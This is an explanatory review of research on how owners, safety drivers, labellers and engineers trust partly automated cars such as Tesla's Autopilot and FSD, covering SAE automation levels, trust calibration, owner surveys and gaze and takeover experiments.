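# Do the people who supervise and train partly automated cars trust them?

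## Who supervises a partly automated car, and what does it mean to trust it?

A partly automated car steers itself and controls its own speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are the best-known examples, and most large carmakers sell something similar. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites one count in which these cars rose from 2.9% of new US car sales in 2019 to about 46.5% by mid-2022, and a broader count that reached 85% in 2022.

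Owners monitor these systems, and so do the companies' test drivers, remote staff, software engineers and workers who label driving video. They all have some view of how well the cars drive, but they see very different parts of that driving.

### The levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what turns up, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. Its six levels describe how much of this a system does. Level 0 features warn the driver or step in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, which is called partial automation. A Level 3 system does all of the driving in limited conditions, but a human must take over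 on request. A Level 4 system needs no human as a fallback so long as the vehicle stays within set limits, such as one district of a city. Robotaxis are the standard example of this driverless operation. A Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere.

For a supervisor, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the human to take over, but a Level 2 system doesn't guarantee the driver that time. It does only a limited part of the work of detecting and responding to objects, so it may miss a stopped lorry without giving any sign. The driver then has to notice both the lorry and the car's failure to slow, and brake, in the time an ordinary driver would have to deal with the lorry alone. The human is therefore responsible at every moment. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout on SAE's chart,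 tells Level 2 users that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the human's role as "You Drive, You Monitor".

An automation level describes who is responsible for what, not how well the system drives, so a Level 2 system can be very capable. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a car is Level 2 because its manufacturer says a human supervisor is responsible for safety; in practice, it might be indistinguishable from a robotaxi. FSD (Supervised), the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to owners, is Level 2 despite its name. An owner may therefore watch the car drive competently for hours while Tesla still relies on the owner to catch any mistakes.

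### Five jobs around one system

The owner-driver sees the road through the windscreen and, in many cars, a display of what the software has detected. He or she can brake, steer or switch the system off at any moment, which researchers call a takeover. The driver risks his or her own life, other people's lives and legal blame. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports that Tesla emailed early users of FSD Beta, the test version of the package, to warn them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and tell them to keep their hands on the wheel. Mukherjee and colleagues think this arrangement is unfair because drivers answer for the car's behaviour without the information, training or control they would need to manage it. One of their cases is Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla, on driver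 assist, drifted into a damaged motorway barrier. Investigators blamed gaps in the system's design and Huang's over-reliance on it.

A safety driver uses the same seat and pedals as an owner, but is paid to supervise a test vehicle and told to expect errors. The prototype may be intended to reach Level 4, but until it is ready, the safety driver has to watch it much as an owner has to watch a Level 2 car. SAE International publishes separate advice on training these workers, whom its *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls "in-vehicle fallback test drivers". Nobody requires owners to have comparable training. Safety drivers risk injury, and also their livelihood if they fail to prevent a crash.

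Other workers supervise with less control. A safety monitor rides in a robotaxi and shares the passengers' danger, but does not sit in the driver's seat. The monitor can stop the vehicle or call for help but cannot steer it. A remote operator works in an office with camera feeds and a map, and usually hears from a vehicle only once it is in difficulty. SAE added terms for remote support to its standard in the 2021 revision (SAE International, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). Much of the operator's job is to advise the software, for example about which lane is open, while the software steers. This advice can be wrong. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, showed participants a recorded drive in which the errors included incorrect guidance from a remote support team. The remote operator is physically safe, but may have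 to explain afterwards why the advice was bad or late.

Data labellers work at a desk from recorded clips and never encounter the car on the road. They outline pedestrians, trace lane markings and note what the software got wrong. They can correct the record and complain to a manager, but the drive is already over, and they may never learn whether a later version fixed the fault. Labellers who complain put their jobs at risk. Because a person or filter selects the clips, a labeller could easily see a thousand mistakes and very little of the uneventful driving between them.

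Engineers see the code, the list of known faults, the simulation results and the counts of failures across the fleet. They can change the software and argue for delaying a release, though managers normally decide. Engineers face little physical risk unless they also drive the cars. Their careers are at stake, and often so is the value of their shares in the company, which may gain from an early release.

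Researchers have studied owners through many questionnaires and experiments, and safety drivers through a few interview studies. Most public information about labellers and engineers comes from journalism, lawsuits and leaked documents.

### From fleet video to new software

These jobs form a loop whose general pattern is standard in machine learning, where engineers have a program adjust itself to fit examples instead of writing out every rule. Companies keep the details private, and their methods differ.

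Suppose a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the owner presses the accelerator to override it. The car's computer saves several seconds of video around the takeover and uploads them. A labeller marks the object as a bag. Engineers add the clip to many similar ones and train the software, which means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels. They test the result in simulation and on clips they held back from training. If managers approve, the company sends the new version to the fleet over the air, and the cars then record new clips. Some recent systems learn more directly, by imitating recordings of human driving. For these systems, labellers spend less time outlining objects and more time judging how good the driving was.

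An attentive owner helps test the car. If the owner trusts it too much and lets an error pass, there may be no takeover to trigger the upload, and so no clip. The loop also keeps changing the software that people are judging, so a driver who learned in March where it fails may be wrong about it in May.

### Trust, overtrust and distrust

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated machines, provides the standard definitions. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain.

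How much a person should trust a machine depends on what it can do. Lee and See draw this as a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches capability. They call it overtrust when trust is above the diagonal and exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls below.

In this vocabulary, distrust is always a mistake, which is not how most people use the word. A labeller who says "I don't trust it" about a system that runs red lights is well calibrated. To establish overtrust or distrust, we therefore need to know both how much the person trusts the car and how well the car drives. People usually disagree about how well the car drives.

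Besides being poorly calibrated, trust can lack what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a driver trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one, their trust has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. A driver with high specificity might trust the car to hold its lane on a dry motorway but not trust it at all to turn across oncoming traffic in the rain, a difference that a single overall trust score hides.

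People also base their trust on different things. Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An owner judges mainly by performance, from one car on familiar roads, while engineers know far more about process. Trust that rests on just one of these grounds tends to be fragile, which may be part of why a single frightening moment can undo the trust built over months of easy driving.

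The usual terms for how people misapply automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. For example, drivers may switch a system off for good after it brakes at shadows, even if it has other merits. Abuse is when designers and managers automate what they can without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Critics of Level 2 would say that it fits this description.

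Overtrust makes misuse more likely, but either can occur without the other. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed 103 users of partial automation and found that correctly understanding the system's abilities and limits did not guarantee proper use, so a driver who knows exactly how the car fails may still look at a phone.

The harms of misuse and disuse are hard to compare. Misuse can kill people, while the harm from disuse depends on how much safety the system would have added. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that much of the evidence on this concerns single features, such as automatic emergency braking, which cuts rear-end crashes by about half. We can learn little from that evidence about Level 2 systems as a whole.

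### How researchers measure trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Avetisyan and colleagues showed 70 people real recordings, on a desktop screen, of automated cars driving with and without errors. After each recording, participants filled in the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, rating six items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The team also recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which show arousal but cannot on their own distinguish fear from excitement. The cars' performance affected trust, while information about risk given beforehand made no significant difference. A questionnaire like this is cheap to run and allows comparison between groups, but nobody watching the recordings could get hurt, so the study lacked the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker avoided this problem by questioning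 people who used the systems on real roads, though their method relies on what drivers remember and choose to say about themselves.

Other researchers measure behaviour, such as where drivers look, whether their hands are on the wheel, and how often and how late they take over. These measures are much closer to what matters for safety, but they are evidence of reliance, which Lee and See distinguish from trust. In the scheme they adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. So does driver monitoring, the sensors that check whether a driver is attentive and issue warnings or lock the system if not. A driver may watch the road closely because of repeated warnings, and may take over because the car is moving slowly and someone behind has started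 to hoot.

People whose questionnaire answers suggest complacency towards automation may be better at catching its failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. One experiment under one condition can't support a broad conclusion, but it is a reason not to infer inattention from a questionnaire.

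Journalists tend to ask more bluntly whether a person would ride in the car. Seven of nine former Tesla labellers told Reuters they would not ride in a Tesla operating on FSD, according to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla’s self-driving AI won’t ride in it* (2026). In Lee and See's terms, the answer is a stated intention. The question makes people imagine themselves in the car, but they don't have to act on their answer, which can also reflect feelings about an employer or enjoyment of driving themselves.

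An owner might score 6 out of 7 on a trust scale, still watch the road carefully, and refuse to ride in the back seat with nobody at the wheel. These responses don't contradict each other, because they may concern different things.

### Trust in what?

Lee and See note that people can trust something as broad as an institution or as narrow as one mode of a machine, and that studies of trust between people find no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. With cars, it is easy to confuse trust in the system when a human is watching, trust in the system when nobody is watching, and trust in what the company says about either.

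A partly automated car can be much safer with a supervising driver than without one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99 in 100. Together they will crash about once in 100,000 miles. Without the driver, the software will crash every 1,000 miles. A person could sensibly trust the pair but refuse to ride with the software alone, and a good safety record under supervision would do little to change that person's mind. If the software improves to one error in 10,000 miles, but the driver, lulled by the improvement, catches only 90 in 100, the pair will still crash about once in 100,000 miles.

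Survey questions don't always make clear whether they are about a car with a driver supervising it or a car driving on its own. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker asked Tesla users whether FSD Beta was safer than a human. A user could answer yes with either case in mind, and the two answers would look identical in the data.

Trust in the company's claims is also distinct from trust in its software. Mukherjee and colleagues use "autonowashing", a term coined by Dixon, for marketing that presents driver assistance as more autonomous than it is. An engineer may think the software is good but the advertising is dishonest. An owner's opinion of the software may come entirely from the advertising. Press coverage often fails to separate the two kinds of trust. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* combines them in one headline, although a safety statistic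 can be inflated whether the car is dangerous or fairly safe.

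## How much do drivers trust the systems they supervise, and which drivers trust them most?

Most owners who regularly use partial automation trust it, and many trust it more than any Level 2 system warrants. Their trust depends heavily on which system they use, and somewhat on their experience and temperament. The evidence is what drivers said about themselves in surveys and interviews, and most of them had chosen and paid for the car they described.

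Most drivers say they trust the system when asked about specific functions. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), an online questionnaire, 89% of 641 users agreed that they trusted the car to maintain its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front, and 88% said they monitored its performance most of the time. These answers are compatible, since a driver can rely on the car to keep its distance and still watch it. Answers from people who feel they don't need to watch are more worrying.

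### Three brands and three levels of trust

The best-known figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed regular users of three systems. Among users of Super Cruise, which General Motors fits to Cadillacs, 53% felt comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist, from Nissan and Infiniti. The institute's press release, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), describes these people as comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three systems need an attentive driver to be safe, so this is overtrust regardless of which system drives best.

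Mueller and colleagues surveyed about 200 users of each system, by phone and online. If these were random samples, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to 7 points. The gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two systems is far too large to be due to chance, but the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is much less certain.

Many of the drivers told IIHS that they'd had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, in some cases while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Super Cruise users were also the most likely to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving was safe with the system on.

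Hands-free driving may explain some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches while a camera checks that they are looking at the road, and drivers may conclude from this that they can look away too. But Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required hands on the wheel essentially all the time, and their users were still 30 points apart.

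The two hands-on systems also share the steering differently. ProPILOT's lane centring stays on when the driver adjusts the wheel, whereas Tesla's switches off. This may make ProPILOT feel like help and Tesla's system feel like a replacement for the driver. I find this explanation plausible only because it fits the numbers, and a survey of existing owners can't isolate the effect.

IIHS also points to marketing. Television adverts for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" suggests airliner equipment, while "ProPILOT Assist" at least contains the word "assist". The motoring association AAA found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive unsupervised, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. This supports the general worry about names, but it can't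 show that adding "Assist" helps because the figure pools all three.

The brands also attract different buyers. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while the Nissan and Infiniti owners with ProPILOT Assist included about as many women as men. Age was less closely related to trust. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, yet both groups were far more relaxed than the ProPILOT Assist owners. People who want a car that drives itself may also be more likely to buy a Tesla or a Cadillac. To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign similar drivers to different systems, or at least compare drivers of the same sex and age group across brands.

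It is unclear whether the gap has lasted. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) examines what consumers expect when they steer alongside partial automation and how willing they are to do it. This is relevant to the steering explanation, but the study doesn't repeat the 2022 question. Tesla has since moved FSD out of Beta, and current buyers may differ from the early adopters of 2022.

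### The same drivers, two systems

Comparisons between brands don't separate the effect of the car from the effect of who buys it. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker largely avoided this problem, because 82% of their 103 interviewees used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, which also attempted to drive on city streets and turn across traffic. On a five-point scale, 93% trusted Autopilot, including 55% who trusted it a lot, and nobody distrusted it. Only 42% trusted FSD Beta, and 36% distrusted it.

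Neither loyalty to Tesla nor temperament can explain a difference of that size, since both products are Tesla's and mostly the same people rated them. Their trust had some resolution, in Lee and See's terms, because they gave the higher rating to the system with the easier task.

It is more doubtful that the ratings were also well calibrated. Three-quarters of the interviewees agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues, which is more than a driver can learn from personal experience. One of them had covered 30,000 miles and felt safe 99% of the time, but a driver can learn very little over that distance about a fault that appears once in a million miles.

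When Nordhoff and Hagenzieker asked interviewees whether Autopilot made driving autonomous, 79% said no, and 90% knew that it was a hands-on feature. By contrast, IIHS president David Harkey had concluded from the three-brand survey that early adopters still understood the technology's limits poorly. The difference may come from the samples, since Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviewees were unusually well educated and 30% of them were engineers.

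Yet these knowledgeable drivers also misused the systems. One described opening a packet of antacids with both hands while the car drove. Another felt safe enough to look away from the road for a couple of minutes, and a third held the wheel only to satisfy the car's checks. Misunderstanding therefore can't be the only source of the comfort that IIHS measured. A driver may know the rule and decide, after months of uneventful motorway driving, that it is too strict. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* describes similar behaviour, but it draws on the same 103 interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

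### Experience, personality and age

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker sorted what people told them into 29 factors that might affect trust and the feeling of safety. They used a program to count how often words connected with each factor appeared near words for high or low trust. The differences were largest for understanding of the system, which appeared near high trust 170 times and low trust 10 times, and for software updates, which appeared near high trust 167 times and low trust 5 times.

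These raw differences are a little misleading because the program found few expressions of low trust for any factor. Across all the factors, it counted 1,127 pairings with high trust and 69 with low, or about 16 to 1, so the 17 to 1 for understanding is about average. Experience (95 to 2) and software updates do stand out, while neuroticism (18 to 3) has relatively more low trust than average. The low-trust counts are so small that a few more remarks would change the ratios, and two words can appear near each other without either thing causing the other. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker also didn't check whether a second person would have sorted the interviews the same way.

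The personality findings, at least, agree with earlier research. People who were nervous or tense when driving manually tended to trust the automation less. Earlier studies that Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite found more trust among thrill-seekers and less among people who believe they control what happens to them. One of their interviewees, an engineer who loved testing such systems, claimed not to mind if the car drove off a cliff. Such a person may report feeling safe without having judged how well the car drives.

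Some drivers trusted the car partly because they had come to trust their own driving less. Older interviewees and those with impairments mentioned slower reflexes and worse eyesight, and one who had been in two accidents said they trusted the car's features more than their own driving. Trusting the car more than themselves could be quite reasonable, but a Level 2 system relies on the driver to take over when needed, and a person with slow reflexes may be slow to do so.

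Technical expertise seems to have made drivers less trusting, at least at first. Some interviewees with a background in software said they would never trust any program completely. Warnings also made some owners less trusting. One reasoned that trusting FSD Beta was against Tesla's own instructions. But dealers gave little training, and several people said they had initially used the systems badly as a result.

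### How comfort grows, and what happens on returning to the wheel

Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed 17 FSD users between March and July 2024 to trace how their comfort with the system grew. Fifteen said they used it for at least 90% of their driving. Their confidence had mostly grown gradually, through repeated drives on which the car behaved consistently.

A few dramatic moments also strongly influenced drivers' trust. One driver recalled a storm in which they could barely see through the windscreen, yet the car drove perfectly. Another said the car had noticed a cyclist they had missed, and in a third case the car swerved away from someone who ran a red light. Drivers called such events "saves". They are persuasive but weak evidence about overall safety, because the driver can't know what would have happened otherwise and is unlikely to count the dangers the car created as carefully.

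Drivers also felt comfortable because they had less to do. The driver who remembered the storm drove only about a mile of a 600-mile trip manually. Others found long journeys less tiring, although one admitted to briefly falling asleep on the motorway.

Some participants felt less confident when they went back to driving manually. One described feeling nervous, and another sometimes switched FSD off "just to stay sharp". Drivers can come to trust the car more relative to themselves either because it has performed well or because they have lost confidence in their own driving, and the two may feel much the same to them. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common unease about manual driving is, or whether the drivers' skills had declined along with their confidence.

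Familiarity did not always increase trust. One driver never fully trusted the car because, at some familiar junctions, it behaved the same way 98 times in 100 and then suddenly did something else. Another had to rebuild trust after every software update by relearning what the car could do reliably. In Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's counts, however, updates appear mostly alongside high trust.

Several people limited their trust to certain roads. One used FSD only in traffic and on road trips, and another avoided it on city streets because it made more bad decisions there. Mukherjee and colleagues treat this selective use as one way drivers keep supervision manageable.

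### Drivers' theories of why the car errs

To decide where to trust the car, drivers need some idea of why it fails, and manufacturers give them little help. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US owners about the explanations they had worked out for themselves. Twelve drove Teslas, two Polestars, one a Chevrolet and one a Mitsubishi.

One owner thought the car stopped in crowded streets because it sensed too many things at once. Another, who had crossed empty stretches of Montana and North Dakota, thought it stopped working when it had too little to sense. A third had seen it swerve around a deer but drive straight through large boxes and potholes, and a fourth concluded that it would avoid only things that looked like traffic cones. Drivers who tried to explain sudden braking on a clear road mostly failed. One blamed the shadows of bridges, and another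 suggested that the camera had mistaken something for a hole, but admitted they hadn't worked it out.

Drivers turned these ideas into rules. One kept the system off among crowds of tourists. Another knew to brake when leaving a highway for a rural road, because the car slowed too late for the new limit. Such rules give trust what Lee and See call specificity. They can be useful even if the ideas behind them are false. A driver who believes that crowds "overwhelm" the car will take over in a crowd, which is a good precaution whatever the software is doing.

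Drivers' theories become risky when they apply them to new situations. Someone who has watched the car avoid a deer might conclude that it detects all large obstacles and trust it to stop for an overturned lorry. Drivers also have few ways to test their ideas. Only one of the 16 drivers described actively using the button that sends Tesla's engineers a recording of a problem. The car later did better on the gravel road he had reported, but he couldn't tell whether his reports were the reason.

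Even two owners who both drove a Tesla Model Y with FSD Beta had different attitudes towards it. One said the car had never handed back control without a good reason. The other described always being a hundredth of a second away from grabbing the wheel, and found it exhausting. On the motorway, though, this driver felt free to sing, dance and eat dinner, so long as they held the wheel and looked ahead.

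### Owners and the general public

The public sounds much more wary than owners. AAA interviewed more than 1,000 US drivers in January 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Six in ten would be afraid to ride in a truly self-driving car, while 13% would trust it, up from 9% a year earlier, according to AAA Oregon/Idaho's release *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*. These attitudes can change quickly. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports that the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023.

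More recent polls have found similar results. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Of these, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in a driverless car, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable.

AAA's 13% and the 93% who trusted Autopilot are not directly comparable, because AAA asked people to imagine riding in a car that drives itself, while Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviewees rated a system they supervised. The IIHS question about not watching the road is somewhat closer to AAA's, and the share of owners who were comfortable ranged from 12% for ProPILOT Assist to 53%. The 12% is close to the public's 13%, but that may be a coincidence, since the two surveys used different wording and were more than two years apart.

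Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, published on another AAA club's site, reports that drivers put better vehicle safety systems ahead of self-driving technology. AAA's respondents, then, weren't rejecting driver assistance. Someone could tell AAA they fear self-driving cars and still be happy to use lane centring.

### Did owners trust the car before they bought it?

Owners chose these systems, and many paid extra for them. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker recruited interviewees through interest groups on Reddit, Facebook, Discord and Twitter, then through those interviewees' contacts, and 91% were men. Mukherjee and colleagues also used social media and referrals. Perry and Ammari added a volunteer platform and flyers at charging stations, which probably widened the range of owners a little. People who join a forum about a car tend to like the car, and they may not want to tell a researcher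 that they wasted their money.

The samples are also biased toward people who kept using the system. IIHS surveyed routine users of partial automation, and both 2026 interview papers required at least six months' experience, so a driver who disliked the system and gave it up after a week would appear in none of these samples. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence of how common disuse is, and they probably overstate how much the average buyer trusts the technology.

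The same bias makes the owners' distrust more informative. Enthusiasts recruited from Tesla forums had good reason to speak well of FSD Beta, but 36% of them said they didn't trust it. Selection seems unlikely to explain that figure, although forum members may see more videos of the software failing than other owners do.

Experience could explain part of the difference between owners and the public. Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. In a survey by the car-services company Cox Automotive, 83% of people who had tried a robotaxi said the ride had improved their opinion, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But nervous people are less likely to get into a robotaxi, so some of the gap Pew found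 must have existed before the ride. Pew found that 5% of people had taken a driverless ride, while Cox's figure was 18%, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. This difference suggests that the surveys' samples or questions differed considerably.

A better test starts with people who haven't already chosen the technology. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes drivers who spent several weeks driving in real-world settings. They had no previous experience of vehicle automation, according to Safe Home Alabama's page on the study. Over time they became more willing to give up control and more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely. They had volunteered, so they may have been more curious than most people. But they hadn't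 bought the system, so their growing comfort suggests that some of owners' trust comes from using these cars.

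## Does a driver who trusts the system watch the road less?

Drivers who trust the automation more tend to look at the road less, at least when they have something else to look at. The link is weaker among drivers who have to supervise the system. Supervising also takes more than looking, because a driver can see an obstacle and still hit it, believing that the car will avoid it.

The evidence comes from driving simulators, a test track and cameras in cars on public roads. Unlike the owner surveys, it is mostly about drivers' behavior rather than their own accounts. The samples are small, and several of the experiments used automation more advanced than Level 2.

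### Why it is hard to watch a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described how designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. People are left with the rest, which is usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at monitoring and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

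Bainbridge drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that ticked round a dial and occasionally jumped twice as far as usual, a task much like a radar operator's. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much longer than half an hour if almost nothing happens.

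Taking over is also hard because skills fade without practice, and someone who has only been watching lacks the detailed sense of the situation that comes from manual control. Machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, so the out-of-practice operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training.

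Suppose a partly automated car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is one error in nearly 17 hours of driving. A driver who checked the road every three seconds would make 20,000 checks in that time, and only one would coincide with the error. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a paper on how people assign blame, summarises the research on drivers who supervise these cars. Their minds wander when the task is monotonous, even if they don't pick up a phone. They then need time to work out what is going on around them, and if the car fails suddenly, they may not have it.

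Even a driver who thinks the software is dreadful will get bored. In a video, a driver who has decided not to look may be indistinguishable from one whose attention has drifted, so a fall in attention over a long drive doesn't by itself show that trust has risen. Researchers have to measure both attention and trust to link them.

### Trust and gaze

Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues studied this in 2016 with 35 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while the participants worked on a visually demanding task, and an eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to check on the automation. Those who reported more trust checked less often. Those whose trust grew during the session also checked less as it went on. This second result is more persuasive because it compares drivers with their earlier selves, so a stable trait, such as being a relaxed person, can't easily explain it.

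Other experiments had similar results. According to *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, participants with more trust monitored the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task and had lower skin conductance. French researchers studying Level 4 automation divided drivers into trustful and distrustful groups and found that the trustful ones spent less time monitoring the road.

But all these drivers had something else to do, and the more advanced systems allowed them to do it. Looking away from those systems wasn't a failure to supervise, because they didn't need supervision. The experiments show that trust affects how people use the freedom to look elsewhere, which a Level 2 driver isn't supposed to have.

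In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) had 34 people wear eye-tracking glasses in a simulated Level 3 car, with no secondary task to do. Participants rated their trust in the system once, at the end, from 1 to 7. Their trust had no significant relationship with how long or how often they looked through the windscreen, whether they or the car was driving.

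Trust did have some relationship with looking at a tablet mounted in the car. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that trusting drivers turn from monitoring to secondary tasks, but the tablet was the car's own display. It showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, and it had the button for handing over control, so a driver supervising the car had good reason to look at it.

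The fitted curve for time spent looking at the tablet while the car was driving is also oddly shaped. It is roughly a U, with the most and least trusting drivers looking longer than those in the middle. The paper describes this as gaze rising with trust. An equally good guess is that the distrustful drivers were checking what the car had detected.

Cai and colleagues also claim that trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer and the central mirror. The only significant result of this kind in their tables is that, while the automation was on, drivers with more trust took longer to first glance at the mirror. The tables report 78 tests of whether trust predicted some aspect of gaze. Eight are significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. Seven of the eight concern the tablet, so there may be a real link between trust and how drivers look at the tablet.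 The study gives little reason to think that trusting drivers neglect the road, though 34 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Its measure of looking ahead also included the landscape on both sides, so drivers looking at the scenery would count as attentive.

### Less trust, the same amount of looking

A team in Munich tested conditions closer to those of a real Level 2 owner. They had 45 people drive a 25-minute simulated city commute five times over about two weeks, in a car that steered and controlled its speed but needed supervision. The participants had a tablet with quizzes and videos within reach, and a camera system warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds.

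For 22 of the participants, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times in every drive, for instance in heavy rain or at a difficult left turn, and prompted them to take over. The second group trusted the system less. Yet both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, and that share didn't change significantly over the five drives. The five-second warnings probably prevented larger differences. In the group with perfect automation, individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives, but the researchers didn't test this statistically.

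The groups did differ in how quickly they reacted to a failure, with significantly longer reaction times in the group used to perfect automation. Near the end of the last drive, the car approached a construction barrier without slowing or warning the driver. A sign with a very low speed limit stood 50 metres before the barrier, nearly six seconds at the car's speed, so an attentive driver had time to act. In the group used to perfect automation, 19 of 22 drivers intervened only after passing the sign or not at all. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who crashed. In the other group, 15 of 23 reacted that late, four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed.

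These drivers may have been quicker because they trusted the system less, but practice alone might explain the difference, since they had already taken over from the car at least 20 times. The researchers also ran the two groups about six months apart instead of assigning people to them at random. Still, the comparison suggests that the total time drivers spend looking at the road is a poor guide to how they will respond when the car fails.

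### Eyes on the obstacle

On a test track in Sweden, Victor and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees supervise an automated car that followed another car at up to 70 km/h (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). None of the employees worked on automation or as test drivers. The automation drove almost flawlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved and revealed an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

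In the first of three experiments, the researchers gave 30 people only brief instructions. They described the vehicle as a self-driving car that could handle the whole drive, but asked participants to supervise it anyway. Everyone looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight. One person gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, the longest lapse. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one participant started to steer before it did. Afterwards, 16 said they had felt no impulse to intervene, most often because they trusted the car.

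Those instructions could reasonably have led people to think that supervision was a formality. In the second experiment, 16 new participants therefore read a two-page manual on the system's limits and their responsibility for safety. They also got a warning whenever they looked away for too long. These changes largely kept their eyes on the road, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But the car no longer braked for the obstacle, a rubbish bag, and five of the 16 drove into it.

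All five drivers who hit the bag were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds before the crash. One had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". Two had decided not to intervene. On a seven-point scale, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with about 3.5 for those who avoided the bag.

For the third experiment, Victor and colleagues gave 60 more people classroom training about a week beforehand, with explicit examples of obstacles the car would not brake for. Half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) crashed, only slightly lower than the rate among people who had only read the manual (five of 16, or 31%). Across the two experiments in which drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 of 76 hit it while looking at it.

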